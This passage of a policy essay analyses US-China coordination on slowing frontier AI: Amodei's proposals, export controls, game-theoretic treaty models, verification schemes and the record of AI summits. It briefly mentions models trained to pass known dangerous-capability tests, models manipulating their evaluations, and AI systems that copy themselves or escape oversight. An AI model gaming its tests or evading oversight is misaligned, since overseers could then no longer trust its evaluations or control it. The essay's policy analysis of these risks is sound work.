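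### The Chinese reading

The Chinese experts in Qi's article saw little difference between Amodei and the officials who had turned him down, since they thought both wanted to keep China behind. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said that American companies had grown nervous about Chinese models and wanted everyone else to slow down while they carried on. The Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned more generally against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

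It is unclear how senior the source of the harsher reaction was. CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"* attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to a commentary in the Global Times, while Alberto attributes it to President Xi Jinping. The newspaper is the more likely source. A hostile newspaper column would leave Beijing more room to negotiate than a public refusal by its president.

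Amodei's Chinese critics can fairly call part of his plan containment. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that his essay asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. He also wanted to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". But containment doesn't explain why he would also slow down his own company or seek an agreement with China.

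Suspicion of Anthropic's financial motives was common in both the United States and China. Months before Karpf, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that an earlier warning from Anthropic came days after the company reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. Anthropic may well gain from rules that burden its rivals, but that doesn't make its estimate of the danger wrong.

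### From September to December

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic had also put new frontier releases on hold until it got better at detecting misuse. These steps slowed Anthropic at least a little, though Ma had predicted that no company would slow down.

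If every American developer had stopped for those six weeks, the national lead would have shrunk by six weeks at most. But the others carried on, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A company that slows down alone mainly risks its own position, because the country's lead depends on its most advanced developer.

Amodei also outlined a law that would require developers to assess risks, test models and admit outside evaluators. It would also make them wait before using a new frontier model to build its successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* reports that this wait would be 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. If a company finished a new model every six months, a 90-day wait would take up half of each cycle. The company could still use older models for research during the wait, so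 it would lose much less than half its speed.

Amodei still rejected a pause, partly for fear of authoritarian states. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. His answer would show whether his disagreement with people who want a halt is mostly about China. Thezvi also reports that the outside evaluators haven't received the full access the companies promised, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

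Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI outright. According to *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. A new majority could make a federal law on AI more likely, but Trump can veto any bill it passes.

### China's approval of AI services

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) call it a fallacy to assume that China won't restrain itself, as the case against slowing down alone usually does. China has regulated recommendation algorithms since 2021 and generative AI since 2023. Before a company can offer an AI service to the public, it must pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. More than 700 models had completed the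 filing by the end of 2025. Products must display their filing numbers, and the regulator can fine a company, suspend its service or blacklist it.

This rule on release is stricter than anything in American federal law, where review before release is voluntary. Chinese companies already have to test their models before release, and they have kept releasing competitive ones, which undermines the claim that such testing would put American companies at a unique disadvantage.

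China's filing regime covers only services for the public, not a developer's own use of a model for research, so it does little to slow progress at the frontier. A filing also does not control what people abroad do with open weights after they download them. Many of the test prompts are political, so a chatbot that passes by refusing to discuss Tiananmen Square may still look for weaknesses in a power grid when asked.

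The figure of 700 models shows that many companies got through the process, but not how many failed, how long the others waited or what they changed. If nearly everyone passes within a few weeks, the assessment does little to restrain companies.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite China's response when the US approved limited exports of the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip. Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying it, even though it was better than the domestic chips available to them. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that a country in an all-out sprint to build the most capable AI wouldn't refuse the better chip. That seems right, but a country would refuse it if it expected a long race and wanted its own chip industry for the later years.

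China's record is therefore a much better answer to the objection against American limits on release than to the one against American limits on development. China already has its own restraints on release, but nobody has shown that it would slow development if the United States did, except to the extent that it would have less to copy.

### Protecting the lead with export controls

American export controls limit sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to foreign buyers. They are meant to keep Chinese developers short of computing power, so that the United States stays ahead and has time to be careful. In early 2025, well before he called for a slowdown, Amodei wanted to use export controls to hold a two-year lead over China and devote part of that time to safety, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*. By late 2026, estimates of the lead were well under two years, which left much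 less time for safety work.

He now argues that tighter controls, better security and action against smuggling could widen the lead over the next three to five years. Anthropic likewise describes computing power as the most important ingredient of frontier AI and warns against making it easier for China to catch up. The estimates from IFP partly support this. If distillation always halves the gap, how long the leader can slow down depends only on the lead it gets from computing power, which chip controls protect.

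Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that the gap narrowed over three years of tightening controls. They think the controls may have contributed by forcing Chinese companies to develop cheaper and more efficient models. They note that on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026.

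That is good evidence that the controls didn't stop Chinese AI from spreading, but weaker evidence that they backfired at the frontier, because nobody knows how far Chinese developers would have got with all the chips they wanted. Popularity on OpenRouter also reflects price. ChinaTalk finds little reason to expect developers with fewer chips to discover better methods faster, since those with more chips can run more experiments.

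Substitution is a stronger objection in the long run. Every chip that Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, or that Beijing tells them not to buy, is a potential sale for a Chinese manufacturer. According to Astral Codex Ten, China estimates that it needs about ten years to catch up in chip production. On that schedule, controls could protect a slowdown of a year or two now and still leave the United States with less influence over Chinese AI later.

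In June 2026 the United States used export controls on an AI model for the first time, cutting off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that this taught foreign customers not to rely on American AI. Sakana, a Japanese developer, soon advertised its own model as free from the risk of export controls. Controls on chips deny rivals hardware they need to build AI, but controls on finished models also drive away customers whose spending funds the country's lead.

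Export controls also make an agreement harder to reach. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". China would then have to accept limits on AI while the United States kept working to make it fall further behind. The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for verifiable limits, but it would then give up part of the lead that protects it if China cheats.

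Even a larger lead might not persuade Washington to slow down. Qian asked people there how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it felt comfortable slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that the worry doesn't depend much on the measured gap, because people keep finding other Chinese advantages to fear, such as electricity or engineering talent. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't turn the extra power into AI without the chips. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks Amodei which abilities the lead has to be in and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination. Unless a government says in advance how large a lead it needs, officials can answer every proposal to slow down by saying that the country should get further ahead first.

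## What makes an agreement on restraint hold

A country that won't give up its lead for safety needs others to slow down too, and no world authority can make them. An agreement between countries therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to stay in and comply.

In the earlier five-country example, each country gets 50 if all five restrain AI by 10. An agreement on restraint can fail in three ways. First, one country might refuse to join. The other four would then restrain by only 8 each, and the outsider would get 66. Second, a country might join and cheat. If it secretly drops back to 2 while the others stay at 10, it gets 82. Third, the agreement might require too little. If all five countries promised to restrain by 2, they would all keep the promise, because each would do that much anyway.

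A country gains 32 by cheating in secret but only 16 by openly refusing to join, because the other countries reduce their own restraint when they can see that one is missing. Inspections help against cheating but not against a country that never signed.

### How large a coalition can hold together

Barrett's 1994 paper *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* analyzes how many countries would stay in an agreement that each was free to leave. His reasoning also applies to the five countries, where each unit of restraint adds 2 to every country's payoff and restraint of r subtracts r²/2 from the payoff of the country that adopts it.

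Suppose m countries form a coalition and choose what is best for them as a group. One more unit of restraint from any member is worth 2 to each member, or 2m in total, and costs about r. Each member therefore stops at r = 2m. Outsiders still choose r = 2.

| Members | Restraint by each member | Total restraint | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | – | 18 |
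| 2 | 4 | 14 | 20 | 26 |
| 3 | 6 | 22 | 26 | 42 |
| 4 | 8 | 34 | 36 | 66 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 | – |

A member deciding whether to leave should compare its payoff with an outsider's payoff in the row above. In a coalition of four, it gets 36 and would get 42 outside. Leaving cuts its cost of restraint from 32 to 2, saving it 30. But the three remaining members then count the benefit to three countries instead of four, so each reduces its restraint from 8 to 6. Together with the leaver's own cut, this lowers total restraint from 34 to 22, which reduces the leaver's benefit by 24 and leaves it with a net gain of 6.

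A country that leaves a coalition of three gains 16 and loses 16, so it has no reason to leave. An outsider has no reason to join, since its payoff would fall from 42 to 36. A coalition of three is therefore stable, but only just. A country that leaves a coalition of all five gains 48 and loses 32, so full membership holds only if something else reduces a lone outsider's payoff by at least 16.

The gain from leaving a coalition of m members is (b²/2c)(m − 1)(m − 3), which is zero at three members regardless of b, c and the number of countries. With five countries, the stable three-member coalition provides 12 of the 40 extra units of restraint that full cooperation would bring. With twenty countries, it provides 12 of 760. Barrett similarly found in other versions of his model that agreements could attract many members only when cooperation had little to add.

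This is discouraging for a treaty among all the world's countries, but only a few of them can build the most capable AI systems. A pact between two countries is stable in the model, because each gets 20 inside it and 18 without it. By Epoch AI's estimate, the United States and China have more than 80 percent of the computing power added since 2022, so a pact between them would cover most of the activity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, starts from a coalition led by these two countries. But the model leaves out rivalry, and a competitive advantage worth just over 2 would be enough to make a country leave.

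### Asking for less

Requiring less restraint can also help an agreement survive. If all five countries promise restraint of r and one secretly drops back to 2, that country gains (r − 2)²/2, which is 32 when r is 10 but only 8 when r is 6. With r at 6, each country still gets 42 if nobody cheats, compared with 18 without an agreement. Lowering r from 10 to 6 halves the restraint above 2, which cuts the gain from cheating by three quarters but keeps three quarters of the agreement's benefit.

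The benefit of restraint may not increase smoothly. If a model is dangerous above some level of ability, a rule that lets everyone go slightly past that level achieves very little. Nobody knows where such levels are, and treaty proposals differ widely in what they would require. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposals that would start regulating models at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

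### Agreements on weakest-link goods

Agreements on weakest-link goods hold much better. In the earlier example, each country gained 10 for every unit by which the lowest level of restraint rose. An agreement on a restraint level of 10 again gives each country 50. But a country that drops back to 2 lowers everyone's safety, including its own, and ends up with 18. It loses 32 by cheating, the same amount that a cheat gained in the sum case.

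Other countries don't have to punish such a country, but they do have to convince it that they will show restraint too. An agreement to keep the weights of a dangerous model off the internet comes close to this case. Each government would lose by breaking the agreement, as long as it believed the model was dangerous and the others kept their weights private.

A country that doesn't believe in the danger is a bigger problem. Suppose the fifth country puts no value on safety. It does nothing, so the other four gain nothing by restraining, and everybody gets 0. The four could pay it to take part. Restraint of 8 costs the fifth country 32, so a payment of 8 from each of the others covers it, and each of them still gains 40 after paying. But a country that does fear the danger could pretend not to, so that the others pay it too.

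### Clauses that require enough members

Many treaties take effect only after enough countries have ratified them. If the five-country agreement on a sum good needs all five, a country that refuses leaves everyone contributing 2 and gets a payoff of 18 instead of 50, so it should sign. But carrying out the threat would also hurt the other four, who would get 18 each instead of the 36 they could get by going ahead without the fifth. They therefore have good reason to drop the clause after a refusal, and a country that expects this will stay out to get 66.

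The clause is believable for a weakest-link good, because the other four gain nothing by going ahead without the fifth.

A minimum participation requirement also gives bargaining power to whichever country joins last. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed ratification by countries that produced at least 55 percent of the industrialised world's carbon dioxide in 1990. Once the United States had pulled out, the treaty couldn't take effect without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, months after the European Union had agreed to support its bid to join the World Trade Organization. An AI treaty that required both the United States and China would give each of them similar bargaining power.

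### Trade penalties

A trade penalty could make up the missing 16. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club, whose members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. In his simulations, tariffs of a few percent held a large club together at modest carbon prices, but raising the tariff did not hold it together at the highest carbon price.

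Penalties also hurt the countries that impose them. Each of the four members gains 14 when the fifth country joins, so each would accept losing up to 14 in a trade dispute that was sure to bring the fifth in. Once the outsider has clearly decided to stay out, the dispute only adds to the members' losses.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best-known success. It banned members from trading in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and every country eventually joined. Cheap substitutes also reduced what a country gave up by joining. Without such substitutes, an AI agreement would need a larger penalty for staying out. Customs officers can stop a shipment of refrigerants, but a company in a member country can download an outsider's AI model in minutes, so the penalty would also be easier to avoid.

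### Market access for certified countries

Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan that Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023. Governments would supervise their own companies, and an International AI Organisation would check each country's oversight of AI against international standards and certify the countries that met them. To be certified, a country would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

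In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes using chips in a similar way. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, a country without certified oversight couldn't import the most advanced AI chips. He points out that many steps in making these chips depend on only one to three companies, while each good that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A small group of governments could therefore enforce the rule.

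Both plans are more convincing for third countries than for the United States and China. Portugal needs foreign chips and foreign customers, so it would probably accept inspection to keep them. The threat of losing access to American chips won't persuade China, which is building its own chip industry and has already discouraged its developers from buying Nvidia's H200. If China stayed out, it could also supply other countries that had failed certification. Scholefield and colleagues think other countries would have a powerful incentive to join if the United States and China both adopted such a scheme, but market access can't easily persuade those two to join.

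Restricting chip supplies also limits training more effectively than deployment. A country denied new chips can still run models on the ones it has, and the most common misuse needs very few.

### Payments and shared benefits

Members can pay outsiders to join instead of punishing them for staying out. The fourth country in the example loses 6 by joining a coalition of three. Each of the three gains 10 when it joins, so each could pay it 2 and still be 8 better off. But each payer would then get 34, and could get 42 by leaving. Payments bring in new members but make leaving more tempting for existing ones, so they work best when the payers have some other reason to stay.

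The Montreal Protocol combined its trade ban with a fund that helped poorer countries pay for the switch to safer chemicals. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that arms control bodies also help their members. The chemical weapons organisation helps with peaceful chemistry, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) with nuclear power. An AI agreement could similarly offer members safe AI applications.

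Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives. They cite research that found treaties more effective when they dealt with trade or finance and included ways to enforce their rules. It also found that most treaties hadn't achieved their goals.

Access to AI is a weak reward if the giver can withdraw it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2025) warns that a country might think it dangerous to build important services on a model hosted by another country, unless the host made serious commitments to keep it available. A year later, the American order against Fable 5 showed foreign customers how quickly access could end. Handing over the model itself would be a firmer commitment, but the giver would then have to trust the recipient not to misuse or resell it.

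### Restraint that depends on others

Conditional restraint can also hold more than two countries to an agreement. Suppose each of the five countries promises to match whichever of the others restrains least. If one drops from 10 to 9, the other four follow, and every country loses the benefit of five units of restraint. The promise turns a sum good into a weakest-link good, so restraint of 10 by every country becomes stable.

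Threatening to give up restraint if any country cheats works only if the countries can see each other's restraint and will carry out the threat. With five countries, it is doubtful that they would carry it out, because after one cheats, the other four get 36 each if they stay together and only 18 each if they retaliate. The threat is much easier to believe with two countries, because no coalition is left to preserve after one cheats. A mistaken report of cheating could also make every member give up its restraint.

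Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty, in which a country's duty to pause development depends on evidence of danger, regardless of what other countries do. National AI safety institutes would audit every model above a computing threshold during its development. If they found an unacceptable risk, the country would have to ensure that development paused. Scholefield and colleagues also think the treaty could work only if the United States and China were both members.

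Countries may find this easier to sign than a fixed limit, because they give up little unless an institute finds something wrong. But the institutes would often have to judge their own country's most valuable companies, since foreign experts may not get the access needed for the most sensitive tests. A government that expected a rival's institute to be lenient would have little reason to keep its own strict. The tests are also immature, and Britain's institute has said that they can't certify a system as safe.

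The institutes' resources are also uneven. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, puts the annual budget of the main American testing agency at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's. China has no central institute for AI safety, and many of its best experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to companies' models.

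### What a rival can see from outside

Verification is how the members of an agreement assess whether the others are keeping it. Some limits on deployment need little verification. If two countries agree not to release a model to the public, each can see whether the other's companies are selling it. Use inside a laboratory, a ministry or an army is much harder to detect.

Satellites can show where a country builds data centres and power stations, but a data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a model or answering customers. Spies may learn more, though Harack and colleagues doubt that hacking and intelligence work could give a government a reliable, continuous view of every computation in a rival's data centres.

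Limits on AI training are easier to check because training is large. A major training run ties up thousands of chips for months, and inspectors can count chips. The draft agreement led by the United States and China therefore limits the scale of training, checks compliance by tracking chips, and leaves people free to use today's safe applications.

Harack and colleagues give four reasons why deployment is harder to govern than development:

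- People use models in many places, on many kinds of equipment and for many purposes. A request to find weaknesses in a computer system may come from the owner's security team or from a criminal, and the wording may be identical.
- Checking what people do with a model exposes more private and secret information than checking how a company built it.
- A small amount of use may be enough to design a biological or cyber weapon, so inspectors would have to examine a large share of all use.
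- Most existing methods of proving that a model produced a given answer take many times longer than producing the answer did.

This kind of verification also requires strict control of the model, because if anyone can copy it, copies could run in data centres that inspectors don't know about. Verification can therefore work for models that a developer hosts, but not for open-weight models already in circulation.

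### What an inspection would expose

A country has to reveal information to show that it is complying, but revealing it may make the country less secure. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. For example, inspectors who could read everything in a data centre would see the developer's model and code, its customers' conversations and perhaps a government's military plans.

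The inspecting country also has to keep its test questions secret. A developer that knows in advance which questions will test its model for dangerous abilities can train the model to pass.

Simple rules can be checked in less revealing ways. Inspectors could confirm that chips are wired together in a way that makes very large training runs slow and expensive, without learning what any chip is doing. But this wiring would also slow harmless work, and inspectors would learn little about deployment from checking it.

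For more detailed rules, Harack and colleagues propose having computers do the inspecting. Each time a model answers a request, the data centre would record a short code calculated from the whole exchange. This code, called a cryptographic commitment, doesn't reveal the exchange, but it would no longer match if the operator later substituted a different one. The other country would pick some of the codes at random. The operator would send the corresponding exchanges to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and inspected, where software would check them against the rules and report only the result.

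Random checks are good at finding common violations. If one request in a thousand breaks the rules, a sample of 3,000 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one violation. If one in a million does, the chance is 0.3 percent. Sampling would probably catch a country that let its companies ignore the agreement, but probably not a single terrorist asking for help with a pathogen. A government can therefore use it to check whether a rival is keeping its promise, but it won't prevent every misuse.

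### What the Oxford study considers feasible

Harack and colleagues judged whether countries could verify six kinds of agreement in 2025, and whether they could after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
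| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limit is that a country has to be willing to risk misuse of what it shares. The row on data centres matters most for restraint, and it covers both training and deployment. Its "Yes" depends on equipment that nobody has yet installed on a large scale. Some leading chips already have security features that could produce the necessary codes. The alternative is to attach monitoring devices to the network cables between chips, and companies might develop these within months, according to the study. New features inside the chips would take years, and neither country could easily confirm that the other's chips had no hidden functions.

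The study deliberately makes the problem hard, for example by assuming that developers could train large models across many small data centres, which makes its result more reassuring. But it also assumes that governments want verification enough to pay for it and let a rival inspect their hardware, and this assumption seems weaker.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that hasn't been peer reviewed, reaches a similar conclusion. It divides verification into checking the computing that a country declares and searching for computing it has hidden. Power meters could help inspectors find hidden computing in data centres they already know about. If a data centre's declared work should have used only 80 percent of the metered electricity, inspectors would ask about the other 20 percent.

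Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, so that a country that cheats would have to get past all of them. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, separate devices that monitor network traffic, and separate devices that take measurements such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These could start fairly soon, but their effectiveness depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. A country could probably get round the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. All six are for operations with thousands of advanced chips, so they don't cover a small group running a downloaded model.

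Verification technology has progressed too slowly for governments to treat it as ready. In November 2026, sixteen months after the Oxford study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) still described the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and called for more research and testing before the two countries settled on arrangements both could accept.

Governments also have to find out what their own companies are doing before they can prove anything to a rival. According to Delo, no American federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous abilities. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September therefore depends on information that the companies don't have to provide. Each country could fix this part of verification by itself.

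### Confidence in place of trust

Many people think the United States and China must trust each other before they can agree on anything important. The consultant George Chen predicts in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that substance "will come only after mutual trust is built". *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, by MacCarthy and Schonander, recommends building trust through technical exchanges on testing and risk assessment, without binding commitments or matching concessions.

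Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, an opinion piece in Fortune, that a country needs to be confident its rival is constrained but doesn't need to trust it. In her view, the two countries also don't have to agree about privacy, censorship or military AI. She would begin with AI systems that copy themselves, escape oversight or help someone cause a biological disaster, because neither country wants them.

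She also thinks the countries should negotiate when to slow AI development rather than how fast it should go. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, increased attempts by models to manipulate their tests, or an unusual rise in computing use. If the signs showed dangerous abilities arriving faster than safeguards, the countries would slow or stop specified kinds of development.

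Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. The chance of being caught and the penalty only have to be high enough that countries do better by complying. In the five-country example, a country gains 32 by cheating. If the others have a 60 percent chance of catching it, the penalty has to be at least 32 ÷ 0.6, or about 53, which is more than a member gets from the whole agreement. If the agreement requires restraint of 6 instead of 10, a penalty of about 13 is enough. Imperfect inspections can therefore support a modest agreement even when they can't support a strict one.

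Her argument is persuasive about trust but less so about the warning signs. A rival may notice a surge in computing use from outside, but it can't see how much of a laboratory's research is done by AI, or whether a model has tried to fool its testers. The developer would know first, and would have good reason to interpret the evidence in its own favor. The outside evaluators Amodei wants inside companies could help, but Wagman points out that they don't solve the problem between rival states.

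Technical exchanges may convince both governments that the danger is real, although they can't show that a country is complying. In the pause model, equal rivals needed much less confidence in each other when both feared a catastrophe more. A shared understanding of the risk would therefore reduce the verification they need, so the exchanges that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend could help governments reach Wagman's pact.

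### Whether it helps to go first

A country could restrain AI before negotiations begin and hope that others follow. The economist Michael Hoel showed in 1991 that this can backfire. In his model of pollution, a unilateral cut reduces total emissions if the countries never negotiate, although other countries offset part of it. But if the countries later bargain over an agreement, the early cut can leave total emissions higher than if the country had waited.

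The first two-country table shows why. If neither country restrains AI, both get 0, so B would accept a deal in which both restrain and each gets 2. If A has already committed to restraint unconditionally, B gets 4 without a deal and so rejects one that would give it 2. A can no longer offer its restraint in exchange for B's, and each country ends up with 4 units of safety instead of 8. In Hoel's model, countries can choose any amount of restraint, so they may still reach an agreement, but on terms that favour the country that waited. Whether total restraint then rises or falls depends on how quickly the cost of restraint increases in each country.

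American policy on plutonium is a case of restraint that other countries didn't copy. In April 1977, President Carter indefinitely deferred the commercial reprocessing of used nuclear fuel, which separates plutonium that a country could put into bombs. He hoped other countries would hold back too, but France, Britain and Japan went ahead. France and Japan had far less energy of their own than the United States, so they would have given up more by stopping. Carter's decision gave the others no reason to stop, though it didn't necessarily make a later agreement harder.

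Going first worked much better in 1991. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships, and destroy many of them. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps eight days later. The cuts involved no treaty or inspections, and Western governments later doubted that Russia had completed its part. Still, thousands of weapons left service far sooner than they could have under a negotiated treaty. The Soviet Union was falling apart, and both leaders feared losing control of the small weapons scattered across it.

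The difference between the two cases fits the theory fairly well. Bush's offer addressed a danger that Gorbachev also feared, so restraint was in Gorbachev's interest once he believed the Americans were serious. France and Japan already believed the Americans were serious, but they were also sure they needed the fuel. An early move can solve a problem of trust, but it makes free-riding easier for a country that never wanted to restrain itself.

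A step toward restraint builds trust only if a racing country would be unlikely to take it. Suppose country B thinks country A is equally likely to want mutual restraint or to be racing. Suppose also that a country that wants restraint would delay a major release by six months 80 percent of the time, and a racing country would do so 10 percent of the time. If A delays, B should raise its estimate that A wants restraint from 50 to 89 percent. If the delay hurts so little that a racing country would accept it 70 percent of the time, the estimate rises only to 53 percent. Restricting public sales while a laboratory keeps using the model at full speed is closer to the second case. So is calling for restraint together with tighter export controls. When Amodei did this, Chinese commentators read it as containment.

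A country that restrains alone can keep most of its bargaining power by setting an end date. In the two-country table, A could restrain for one year and announce that it would continue only if B joined. A would lose 2 in the first year, and B would gain 4. In the second year, B would get 2 if both restrained and 0 if neither did. If B joined, one year of joint restraint would make up A's loss. If B didn't, A could sell the delayed model as soon as the year ended, but it might not win back the customers and the lead it had lost.

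## What international coordination has delivered and what it costs

Governments began meeting about the dangers of advanced AI in November 2023, when Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. Since then they have produced declarations, reports and joint tests. The most demanding way to judge this record is by whether an agreement changed which AI systems companies released, or where or when they released them.

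National authorities have changed AI deployments several times. Italy's privacy regulator had OpenAI add age checks to ChatGPT, Indonesia and Malaysia got written promises from X, and the US government took Fable 5 off the market. Releases that an international agreement stopped, delayed or altered are much harder to find.

### The record since 2023

None of the arrangements in this table legally obliges anyone to withhold an AI system.

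| Agreement or body | Who takes part | How outsiders can check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | They can't, because it makes no specific promise |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | Companies publish their own safety policies |
| Network of AI safety institutes, from November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU at its launch, without China | Members publish some joint tests |
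| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the United States and Britain | They can't, for the same reason as at Bletchley |
| G7 reporting process, from February 2025 | About 20 companies and other organisations in the first round | The OECD publishes their answers |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue, created in August 2025 | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members in the dialogue | Neither body sets rules to comply with |
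| Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | They can't, because cooperation is voluntary and general |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The two governments | Neither government has published a procedure |

The Bletchley Declaration acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm but set no specific requirements. The Bletchley summit did lead to the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, which summarises the evidence and makes no policy recommendations. Britain and the United States also announced the first government institutes for testing advanced models.

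The Seoul commitments come closest to limiting deployment. The companies, including China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. However, each company chooses its own thresholds and judges its own models. The companies were supposed to publish their policies by the Paris summit, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so shortly before it, so the commitments probably influenced companies' written policies.

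The summits' influence on actual releases is less certain. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards before releasing new models, because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. This changed how the models were deployed, and it followed the procedure set out in Seoul. But Anthropic had published its first policy with this kind of procedure in September 2023, before any of the summits, so some companies might have added the safeguards without them.

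Companies can also loosen such policies. Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic has said it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous threshold without them. This is conditional restraint in which the condition loosens commitments instead of triggering them, so one careless company could release the others from their promises.

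The safety institutes have produced the clearest small successes. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American institute had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and that these could have let an attacker take control of the computer. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Britain's institute sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards, and some of them led to further fixes. These tests changed what people could use, but each institute worked under a voluntary arrangement with the company, so the fixes don't show that the international network was necessary. The network mostly compares testing methods and has no power over releases.

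The later summits attracted more countries but required less of them, as Barrett's model of treaties would predict. In Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that wouldn't have restricted any product. Both signed the Delhi statement, and companies at that summit promised to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages.

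Under the G7 process, companies answer a common set of questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers without checking them. A customer or regulator can compare two companies' descriptions of their testing, but can't tell from those descriptions whether either company delayed a release because of what it found.

China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, disagree about the UN's role. China's Foreign Ministry wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The United States voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, concludes that no international institution has yet made substantial progress on governing AI.

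The Council of Europe has written a binding treaty on AI, but it mainly covers public authorities, exempts national security and lets each country decide how to deal with private companies. The treaty wouldn't stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

### The exchange due by November

China's Commerce Ministry described talks in September 2026 as the first AI dialogue under China's trade consultations with the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials from the two countries had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but announced no agreement. This time the governments set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to nearly identical American and Chinese statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American statement refers to the subject as "super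 intelligence", while the Chinese statement refers to it as AI.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had promised another exchange by November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News later reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. Whether officials met that day remains unconfirmed.

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI on 19 November, during an hour-long meeting in Shenzhen that also covered farm exports and oil shipments. Treasury Secretary Bessent had described a much fuller exchange nine days earlier, in a speech quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump said after the meeting that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but according to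 BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the two leaders hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. iDNES.cz's Czech report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* gives the same account.

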